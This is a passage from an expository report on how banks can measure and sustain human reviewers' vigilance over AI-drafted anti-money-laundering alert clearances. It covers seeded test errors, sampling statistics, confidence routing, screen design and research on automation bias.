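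A bank can also get the model to make a genuine mistake. For the food truck, it could withhold the note about the sale from the model but leave it in the customer's file. The draft would then have the model's normal style and confidence, and a reviewer who opened the file could still discover the problem. Some errors should involve poor judgement about correct facts, since such errors made up most of the wrong decisions in the benchmark of first-line investigations. For every seeded error, the bank should write down which record contradicts the verdict, because without such a record the reviewer has no fair chance of catching the error.

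The queue also needs correct verdicts that look strange, such as one clearing a customer who has an odd but well-documented reason for large cash deposits. If the test counted only the errors reviewers caught, they could score well by being suspicious of everything. Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements next to their planted errors for this reason.

Someone outside the review team has to keep the list of seeded cases and remove them before they can affect a customer or lead to a false report to FinCEN. The bank must also choose how often seeded cases appear. In the worked example, one in 300 of the model's own clearances is wrong. If the bank seeded errors at that rate, it would need 15,000 clearances to include 50 of them. At one in 100 it would need only 5,000, but reviewers would see errors several times as often as they normally do and might become more alert.

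### How much 50 seeded errors can show

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The calculation uses Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

That range means that between three and ten of the 30 wrong clearances in the example would get through. It is narrow enough to distinguish good reviewing from bad, since a team that caught only ten of 50 would have an interval of about 11% to 33%, but too wide to detect modest improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the bank would need about 290 seeded errors before the change and another 290 after it.

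The estimates for individual reviewers are much less precise. If ten reviewers get five seeded errors each, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of someone who catches four is 38% to 96%. Differences in rank based on these scores would mostly reflect luck.

Even the interval for the whole team is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats all 50 results as independent. In practice, results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, because some reviewers are more careful than others. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 50 errors provide only as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62% to 91%. Spreading the seeded errors across more reviewers reduces this problem.

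### Reviewing closed cases again

Seeding errors measures how many mistakes reviewers catch, but the bank also needs to know how many the model makes. To find out, it can have investigators re-examine a random sample of the alerts the model proposed to clear. They should start from the original records and see neither the model's verdict nor the first reviewer's decision. Mixing in some alerts the model proposed to escalate keeps investigators from assuming that every alert should be cleared.

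This takes a lot of work and gives only a rough answer. A random sample of 900 of the 9,000 clearances would contain about three wrong ones. If the investigators found three, the true number among the 9,000 could be from about 7 to 84. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, since there could still be as many as 28 wrong clearances in the full set.

Suppose the bank samples 10% of only the alerts its reviewers closed. The careful reviewer left six wrong closures and the careless one left 24, so the sample would contain an average of 0.6 wrong closures for the careful reviewer and 2.4 for the careless one. It would contain none about 53% of the time for the careful reviewer and 8% of the time for the careless one. If the bank found exactly one, it would learn very little about which kind of reviewer it employed.

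The investigators make mistakes too. If they wrongly object to just 1% of correct clearances, they will raise about nine false objections in a sample of 900, three times the number of real errors, so a senior panel must settle each objection before anyone counts it.

A bank can find more errors with the same number of reviews by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the clearances involve many counterparties, and these contain 20 of the 30 errors. Reviewing 600 of them and 300 of the other 8,000 would find about 12 wrong clearances instead of three. To estimate the total number of errors, the bank has to weight each result by the inverse of that case's chance of being selected. One error among the 300 ordinary cases would count as about 27.

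US examiners also choose samples according to risk. FFIEC tells them to consider weaknesses in a bank's monitoring systems, its risk profile and earlier examination findings. Sampling this way is good for finding problems, but it can't provide an error rate for the whole queue unless the results are weighted. The bank could include its own blind review in the independent testing of its AML programme. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* lists alert management and SAR filing decisions among the things such testing may cover, and leaves the design largely to the bank.

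EDPS adds that sampling comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it finds and doesn't help people whose cases weren't selected. In AML, the bank can at least reopen its review of an account it wrongly cleared and file a late report, though the money may already be gone.

### How these tests can go wrong

Seeded errors may be too obvious. If a draft names the wrong customer or describes payments that don't exist, reviewers will catch it easily and the bank will overestimate how well they do on real mistakes. To check for this, the bank can later give reviewers a mixture of seeded and genuine wrong clearances and ask which are which. If they can tell, the seeded ones need to be more realistic. The bank can also compare catch rates for the two kinds, although it may take a year or more to collect enough genuine ones.

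Errors can also be too subtle. If hardly anyone spots the problem without the model, a low catch rate with it shows that the case is hard and may have little to do with the model's advice. Researchers need an unaided condition to avoid mistaking this difficulty for deference.

Reviewers will probably read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The bank should tell staff that it uses seeded errors, because secret tests would damage trust once people found out, but it doesn't need to say when. It can then compare test periods with ordinary weeks by how long reviewers spend on each alert and which records they open. If they open the account history for 90% of alerts in a test week and 30% in the following month, the test result applies only to test weeks. Time spent is useful for this comparison but should not be rewarded. Peh and colleagues record it without scoring it, because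 reviewers who send on the AI's work unread will be the fastest.

Reviewers may also learn to look for planted errors instead of suspicious customers. A reviewer who notices that the planted errors always involve a missing note will check for missing notes and neglect everything else. The catch rate will rise, but reviewers will wrongly clear real customers as often as before, so the bank has to keep changing the types of error it plants.

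A blind second review has a different weakness because the investigators usually share the first reviewer's training and policies. If everyone at the bank believes a certain pattern is harmless, both reviewers will clear it and the bank will record no error. An occasional outside investigator would help. Neither seeding nor second review can detect laundering that never triggered an alert, or uncover evidence that the bank never collected.

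Only real reviewers working through a real queue can show how much they defer. Using language models to play the reviewers might cost less, but the models may not play the part as instructed. Peh and colleagues tried something similar, telling an AI to act as a candidate who shared too much information or checked too much, and it mostly still behaved carefully. They got better results by adding faults to good work by hand, a method a bank can use to check its scoring.

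## Choosing which cases reviewers get and what they are shown

A bank whose reviewers miss too many wrong clearances can change which cases reach them and what they see before deciding, without retraining anyone. The best evidence on both changes comes from fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which tested them together. The raters were online workers, not specialists, but their job was similar to a compliance reviewer's because they judged an AI's output against sources they could look up.

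### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The raters judged whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the right answers. An AI rater built on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro model did the same task by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and reasoning from them to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the percentage of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence score, so a score near 50% meant the runs had split almost evenly.

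The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right about 75.1%. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers accepted the AI's verdict only where its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences, about one in seven. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%.

The gain amounts to about 30 fewer errors out of 236. It also relied on a majority vote among several raters for each sentence, which few banks could afford. In the next wave of the experiment, single unaided raters were right on about 67.3% of the same 280 sentences, which would have put the combined score at about 88.7%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

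This arrangement, confidence-based routing, works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A bank can check this by grouping past cases by the model's confidence and comparing its verdicts in each group with an answer key the model hasn't influenced. In the DeepMind study, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, but Jain and colleagues warn that many AI raters may not have such a dependable measure of confidence.

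People must also do better than the model on the cases it sends them, and a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person. Routing helped in the DeepMind study because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the sentences got harder. In the benchmark of first-line AML investigations, models did worst on cases with ten or more counterparties, so a bank might reasonably route those to people. It would still need to test how well its investigators handle such cases unaided, because nobody has shown that they do better than the models on them.

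### The errors that never reach anyone

Routing doesn't catch errors the model makes confidently. Based on the published figures, about 125 of the AI rater's 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences that no person saw. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the combined score would have been about 93.5%.

In AML, the most dangerous wrong clearances may well be the ones the model proposes with high confidence. If the model never retrieves the note that the food-truck owner sold the truck in March, the deposits fit a cash business perfectly. Running the model 50 times on the same incomplete file would probably produce 50 proposals to close the alert. Agreement among the runs measures the model's consistency, so it can't show whether the file is complete. A launderer who has prepared a convincing cover story also produces a file with few signs of a problem.

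In the earlier bank example, the model proposes 9,000 clearances, and 30 of them are wrong. Suppose reviewers get only the 15% the model is least confident about, and these contain half the errors, roughly as in the fact-checking study. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will stop 12 wrong clearances, and 18 will get through. If they reviewed all 9,000 just as carefully, they would miss only six. But if they had to hurry through the full queue and caught only 20%, they would miss 24, and sending them only the low-confidence cases would be safer.

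Whether to review a confident closure depends on what a miss costs. Leaving needless escalations aside, review is worthwhile when

(chance the closure is wrong) × (chance the reviewer would notice) × (cost of a miss) > cost of a review.

In the example, 15 of the 7,650 confident closures are wrong, or one in 510. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors would find one in about every 640 closures checked, so the checks are worthwhile if preventing one miss is worth more than that many reviews. A bank might decide that catching a terrorist financier is worth far more than that and catching a small-time fraudster is worth less, which is a reason to choose cases for review by type of crime as well as by the model's confidence. It can also send certain cases to a reviewer regardless of the model's confidence, such as those where the customer's file changed after the model last read it. It should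 also keep re-examining a random sample of the confident closures.

The fact-checking study counted both kinds of mistake equally, so a bank shouldn't copy its 62% threshold. Closing an alert unread should require much more confidence than escalating one, since a mistaken escalation still gets reviewed.

### What helped people with the cases they got

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. "Evidence" here means word-for-word quotations that the AI selected from web pages, with links. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences.

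| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results only | 69% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | About 45% |
| Full arguments for both verdicts | 65% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

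The 45% is derived from the other figures in its row and was not itself published. Search results and evidence were the only help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without measurably lowering it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but caused heavy over-reliance when it was wrong.

The AI's quotations may be accurate even when its verdict is wrong, so they can still help a rater. A rater who sees the quotations without the verdict can reach a different conclusion.

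The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the good and bad effects of the full display nearly cancelled out. In a bank's ordinary queue, where almost every AI verdict is right, the same display could raise average accuracy by close to 15 points while reviewers caught fewer of the errors that matter. A bank that measured only average accuracy in a pilot would therefore choose the wrong display.

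With evidence-only help and majority voting, people judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly, which raised the combined total to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. A third wave supports this explanation. Single unaided raters now judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below those with no help. The combined totals were 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence.

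Experienced compliance staff probably resemble the practised raters more than the beginners. A bank therefore shouldn't count on an evidence-only screen to make its investigators more accurate, but it has good reason to worry about a screen that shows everything. It should also repeat the test as its staff and model improve, because the display that works best for a trainee may not suit the same person a year later.

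### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Another way to stop a verdict from influencing a reviewer is to withhold it until the reviewer has decided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

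When the AI was wrong, people working alone still picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation did so only 8% of the time. Forcing functions, which made people decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it, raised this to 27%, recovering less than half of the drop. The researchers detected no advantage for deciding first over the other two methods. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down more clearly than it supports having them decide first.

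Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the questions, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. At a bank where one closure in 300 is wrong, a five-point loss on the correct ones would mean hundreds of needless escalations for every few errors caught. The figures for AML would differ, but the problem suggests reserving judgement-first review for cases where the model is often wrong, such as the ones it routes to people.

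Later results are mixed. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known logic puzzles. Those who could answer before getting help from ChatGPT scored 66.7%, against 48.8% for those who had it from the start. The first group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions. This suggests that deciding first can reduce under-reliance. Hussein Keke and colleagues propose that people think harder when they notice that their own answer conflicts with another one. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether people resist bad advice.

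Forcing functions do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

This could happen in AML through false confirmation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgements. A reviewer who must commit to an answer before reading much will usually choose "close", because that is nearly always right. If the model then proposes closing too, that feels like a second opinion, and the reviewer may be less inclined to look further.

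A better first question is one the reviewer can't answer from habit. The form could ask where the money went after the deposits, or what the customer currently does for a living. To answer the second question, the reviewer will probably open the customer's file and find that the truck has gone. Even so, deciding before seeing the model's output takes almost as long as reviewing the alert without a model. Bagashvili's bank staff roughly halved their time by using a chatbot, and a bank that makes every reviewer decide first should expect to lose most of that kind of saving.

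### Giving reasons and showing confidence

Banks often want the model to explain its verdict so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, with about 1,600 participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected the items so that the AI was about as accurate as the people, which left room for each to correct the other's mistakes.

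People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without it. Adding an explanation gave no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

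Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious, and that participants who noticed them became more careful. Reviewers have much less chance to learn this way from the subtle errors of judgement that models make on AML alerts.

More recent experiments with language models have also found that a consistent explanation makes people rely more on an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the DeepMind study, the harm persisted when the verdict came with its reasoning and supporting quotations, which is how many compliance products present a case.

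The effect of displaying the model's confidence is harder to assess. Every team in the study by Bansal and colleagues saw it, so the results don't show what effect it had. When participants described how they had used the AI, about 6% said they had accepted its answer if its confidence was above some level, such as 85%. A reviewer who does this is routing cases on their own, and confident errors pass unread even though the bank's records show that a person reviewed them.

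Showing people that the AI had low confidence didn't make them cautious enough either. In the DeepMind study, the AI's stated confidence on the 280 sentences was never above 62%, little better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question. Raters who saw that figure beside the verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. A bank gets more use out of a good confidence score by using it to choose which cases reviewers get than by showing it to them.

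### Making the check cheaper

An explanation may fail to reduce overreliance because checking it takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it proposed went through a wall.

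In small and medium mazes, highlighting the proposed path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, people accepted wrong exits less often when the path was highlighted, because following the line was much quicker than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. In a follow-up with 15 people, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer.

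*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* supports the same conclusion. Its experiments, with 264 and 210 people, used route-finding and proofreading tasks, in which an explanation can directly expose a mistake. Compared with no explanation, partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. Explanations seem to help when they let people quickly prove the AI wrong, but to mislead when they only make its answer sound reasonable.

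A typical anti-money-laundering (AML) draft from a language model might state that the deposits are consistent with the customer's business and that the outgoing payments look ordinary. To check this, the reviewer has to find the account history and reconstruct the argument. If the screen instead shows deposits and withdrawals on one timeline, the reviewer will easily see when money leaves within an hour of arriving. Each claim about the customer should link to the exact note or transaction it relies on, rather than to the front page of the file.

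Torres and colleagues built a prototype that lists contradicting and missing evidence separately and also looks for small changes in the facts that would reverse its recommendation. For the food truck, its output might include "this would need escalation if the business had stopped trading", so the reviewer would know to check whether the business is still trading. However, a valid citation may not support the claim it accompanies. The prototype scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations but only 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims. Nobody has yet tested it with reviewers.

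Making cases easier to check also has a limit that no screen design removes. A wrong path through a maze visibly crosses a wall, whereas no record shows as plainly whether a customer had a good week of sales or was structuring deposits. Better displays should help reviewers catch misread transactions and overlooked notes, but they will help less when every fact is correct and the judgement is poor.

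Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people over-relied less when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but the bonus reduced neither overall errors nor over-reliance on the full display. Fact-checking a sentence takes several minutes, so the raters may already have been doing as much as they could. Paying reviewers to be careful looks less reliable than giving them something they can check quickly.

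### Arguments for both verdicts, or no verdict at all

Showing reviewers explanations for and against a claim might make them think more carefully than showing them a single persuasive explanation, which can mislead them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested this with 80 online workers. Those who read a language model's explanation checked claims faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing workers both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they still did no better than those who used a search engine.

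The DeepMind raters who saw arguments for both verdicts didn't over-rely on the AI, but they gained nothing when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that some ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides. In the content-moderation study described earlier, participants did much better with two-sided arguments than with a single suggestion when the advice was wrong, and not clearly worse when it was right. They were choosing between legal provisions and saw short arguments for each, which is closer to compliance work.

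The evidence supports trying short opposing arguments on difficult alerts. They could do harm on easy alerts, because a model told to argue for escalation will find something suspicious about nearly anyone. Reviewers who see such arguments on every alert will soon learn to skip them.

A simpler option is to have the model flag what deserves attention without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it.

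Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested two kinds of help with about 300 chess players: recommending a move and only signalling them to pay attention. Recommendations improved play at that point in the game more than the signal did. But afterwards, players who had received recommendations made more mistakes and took longer over their moves, while those who had received only the signal played better. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from the signal alone, and weaker players got less. The chess advice was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, but it suggests that experienced investigators may lose little if the model flags the withdrawals on 14 June without recommending a decision.

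### Warning cues

General warnings have a poor record of preventing over-reliance. A reminder to verify had no detectable effect in Skitka's flight simulator. The DeepMind raters learned at the start that the AI could make mistakes and saw a warning above its output every time, but those who got the full display still over-relied on it. When a warning appears on every case, reviewers can't use it to identify the cases that need closer checking.

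A warning that varies from case to case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) follows up the team's earlier trial of physicians who received flawed advice. In the new study, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six fictitious patients. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of them.

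One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three ratings showed complete confidence, and orange in between.

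Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a warning can help professionals using a language model, though the true effect could be anything from trivial to large. The score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from catching errors. The physicians also received both cues at once, so either could have been responsible.

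The cue's reliability depends on the models that produce it. The researchers planted the medical errors, and a second model may spot these more easily than mistakes it would have made itself. On the AML benchmark, every model failed the same 24 of 79 cases. If models fail such cases for the same reason, three of them could agree on a wrong clearance and turn the light green, giving the reviewer even less reason to open the file. Before using such a cue, a bank should check what colour it gives to clearances known to be wrong.

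How often a warning is justified matters too. Half the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so a red light was often justified. In a queue of 9,000 closures, if one in 300 is wrong and the cue turns red for 5% of the sound ones, it will give about 450 false warnings and flag at most 30 errors. Reviewers would soon learn that most red lights are false warnings. A bank could still use the same rating to choose which alerts go to its most experienced staff.

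### One alert on two screens

Here is the food-truck alert as two products might present it. The minutes are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison concrete.

| | Verdict first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the screen | "Recommend closing. Deposits are consistent with a cash business." | Three deposits of $9,500, $9,000 and $8,700 in June, with later withdrawals on the same timeline |
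| Next | Three paragraphs of reasons | Customer notes, newest first, including "sold truck" in March |
| Contrary evidence | In the customer file, behind a link | In its own panel, with a list of missing records |
| Model's verdict | Visible throughout | Hidden until the reviewer records the source of the cash |
| Time for the review the screen encourages | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time for a full check | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |

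A conscientious reviewer would finish sooner with the evidence-first screen, because the records are already in place. The verdict-first screen saves time only if reviewers skip part of the check. The fact-checking study also suggests that reviewing with evidence takes longer. Raters completed about 25 sentences an hour without help in the first wave and about 15 an hour with evidence later, although the later sentences were harder.

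The evidence-first screen works only if it includes the note about the truck. If the model chooses which records to display, it can leave out the same note it missed when reaching its verdict. Ordinary software should load a fixed set of records for every alert, including all recent customer notes, and the model should be able to add records to that set but not remove any.

This comparison of costs across the whole queue assumes that reviewers who see the verdict first catch 54% of wrong clearances, as security analysts did in the phishing trial. It also assumes that the evidence-first screen raises this to 83%, the rate for analysts who saw no verdict. The least confident 15% of clearances again contain half of the 30 errors.

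| Arrangement for 9,000 proposed clearances | Reviewer hours | Wrong clearances caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first for all | 450 | 16 |
| Evidence first for the least confident 15%, no review of the rest | 200 | 12 |
| Evidence first for the least confident 15%, verdict first for the rest | 585 | 21 |
| Evidence first for all | 1,350 | 25 |

Moving from the first arrangement to the third takes about 30 extra hours for each additional wrong clearance caught. Then extending the evidence-first screen to every case takes about 175 extra hours for each further wrong clearance caught.

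These hours assume that the bank allows more time per alert when it changes the screen. If it keeps the old quota, reviewers will have three minutes for a nine-minute check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The hours also leave out needless escalations. In the phishing trial, analysts working without the agent's verdict raised more than twice as many false alarms, so a bank that hides the verdict should expect more work for its Level 2 investigators as well.

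## Keeping reviewers attentive over months

A bank that has chosen its screens well and passed a test with seeded errors knows only how its reviewers behave in the first few weeks. As the model continues to be right, reviewers keep approving its output. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff will stop noticing the model's mistakes. The experiments that gave people wrong advice were too short to show how quickly review quality declines, so the reasons to expect a decline come from other research, some of it much older.

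### Attention fades within half an hour

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. People detected fewer targets after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. About half of the decline typically happens in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's study. In his experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

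The targets in these experiments were brief, so a distracted person missed them, whereas an alert stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Rest also restores attention, so the vigilance decrement can't explain why a review is worse in June than it was in January. It does suggest that reviewers give less attention to the last alerts they close in a long session than to the first, and that short breaks are an easy remedy.

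### Why people miss rare errors

Rare targets are a more lasting problem. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this effect in many other tasks, including reading mammograms and spotting road hazards.

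Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Wrong clearances are about as rare in the bank example used earlier, at 3.3 per 1,000.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion, c), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not measurably change. The effect was not detectably smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in c, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

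This habit does harm in compliance, where a miss usually costs far more than a needless escalation.

Mind wandering may also explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. Mind wandering is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold for reporting a target, because someone who isn't looking will also report few targets. The distinction matters because breaks and variety should help reviewers whose minds wander, whereas reviewers who demand too much evidence need a reason to expect errors.

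All these people were searching pictures, usually for a few seconds at a time, so the percentages don't transfer directly to case files. But people look at fewer items in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The equivalent for a reviewer would be opening fewer records per alert, which a bank could monitor.

### Does a better model make people try less?

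The best-known evidence that it does comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés and chose candidates for their mathematical ability, which an international test had already measured. Some recruiters worked without AI. The rest used an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, depending on their group, and knew roughly how accurate it was. The results for the main groups cover the 32 résumés that followed a practice round.

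| Help | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |

The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the better AI did worse on a finer score that also counted how confident they were in each decision, though the difference was borderline significant.

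The difference in time is much clearer, but it arose because recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each résumé than those working alone. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those working alone, so the better AI didn't measurably reduce effort.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% alone, so recruiters would have done better by deferring to it more. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions gave the two AIs different percentages and also described them in different words, and either difference could have changed how recruiters behaved.

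Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants check facts with and without an AI's estimate of whether each statement was true. Seeing the estimate reduced measures of effort by 9 to 11%, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the information, and accuracy rose from 69% to 72%.

Dell'Acqua suggests that an organisation might get the best results from a lower-quality AI. This would be a bad choice for a bank, because a weaker model would certainly propose more wrong clearances and might not make reviewers more careful. In the aviation experiments, people whose software failed more often were not reliably more alert. Both newer studies involved short tasks, so they can't show what happens to reviewers' effort after six months.

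### Losing the ability to judge

A reviewer can stay attentive and still get worse by losing unused skills, as Bainbridge warned. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that each improvement in a model raises the standard its overseers must meet.

The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure anyone's skill. Still, the risk is plausible for a reviewer who hasn't built a case from raw records in a year. Neither breaks nor a reminder that errors exist would help. A bank can find out whether this is happening only by having reviewers decide some alerts without the model and tracking how well they do.

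### How closing targets work against review

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that people may defer too much even if they are rational and know exactly how accurate the model is. Suppose a correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working the case out costs effort λ. The model is right with probability P(AI), and the person working alone is right with probability P(H). The person does better by accepting the model's answer whenever

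P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

For example, a reviewer might be right 95% of the time after a full check and use a model that is right 90% of the time. A check takes nine minutes, and the reviewer would spend up to an hour to turn a wrong decision into a right one. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model's accuracy is below 95% − 9/60, or 80%, so the reviewer accepts the model's answer. If being right mattered ten times as much, this threshold would rise to 93.5% and the reviewer would check.

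A target for closing alerts raises λ, because each minute spent on one file puts the reviewer further behind on the next. Hardly anyone discovers a wrong clearance, so β is close to zero. Training can't fix this, because the reviewer isn't misjudging the model. A target for agreeing with the model is worse, since it penalises reviewers for catching the model's errors. A bank can set such a target without meaning to, by treating a low overturn rate as proof that the model works and asking reviewers with higher rates to explain themselves.

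Paying people for independent judgment can also go wrong. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice, under three pay schemes with the same maximum payout.

| Bonus for correct answers worked out independently | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 17% | 64.3% |
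| On every image | 13% | 45% | 63.2% |
| Only where the AI had low confidence | 20% | 32% | 65.3% |

Some people who got the bonus on every image admitted choosing to solve images just to collect it, even when they agreed with the AI. The targeted bonus worked better, especially on images where people tend to beat the AI. Accuracy on those images rose from 50% to 57%. But the targeted bonus slowed people down by about 7%, and the overall gain was only one percentage point.

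A bank would do better to reward only justified overturns, meaning those that a second investigator agrees with after reading the file independently, because rewarding every overturn would probably lead to needless ones. An escalation can be justified even if the customer turns out to be innocent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* provides some laboratory support for this kind of reward. People in the study found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more than common ones, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

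Rewarding reviewers for catching errors is hard when there are so few to catch. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as a model improves. Suppose a full check takes six minutes longer than a glance. Even a perfect reviewer then spends an extra hour for each error caught if one closure in ten is wrong, and 30 hours if one in 300 is wrong. Adding one seeded error for every 100 closures cuts the 30 hours to about seven and a half, so reviewers will have to earn most of their credit from seeded errors.

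### Seeded errors as a reminder

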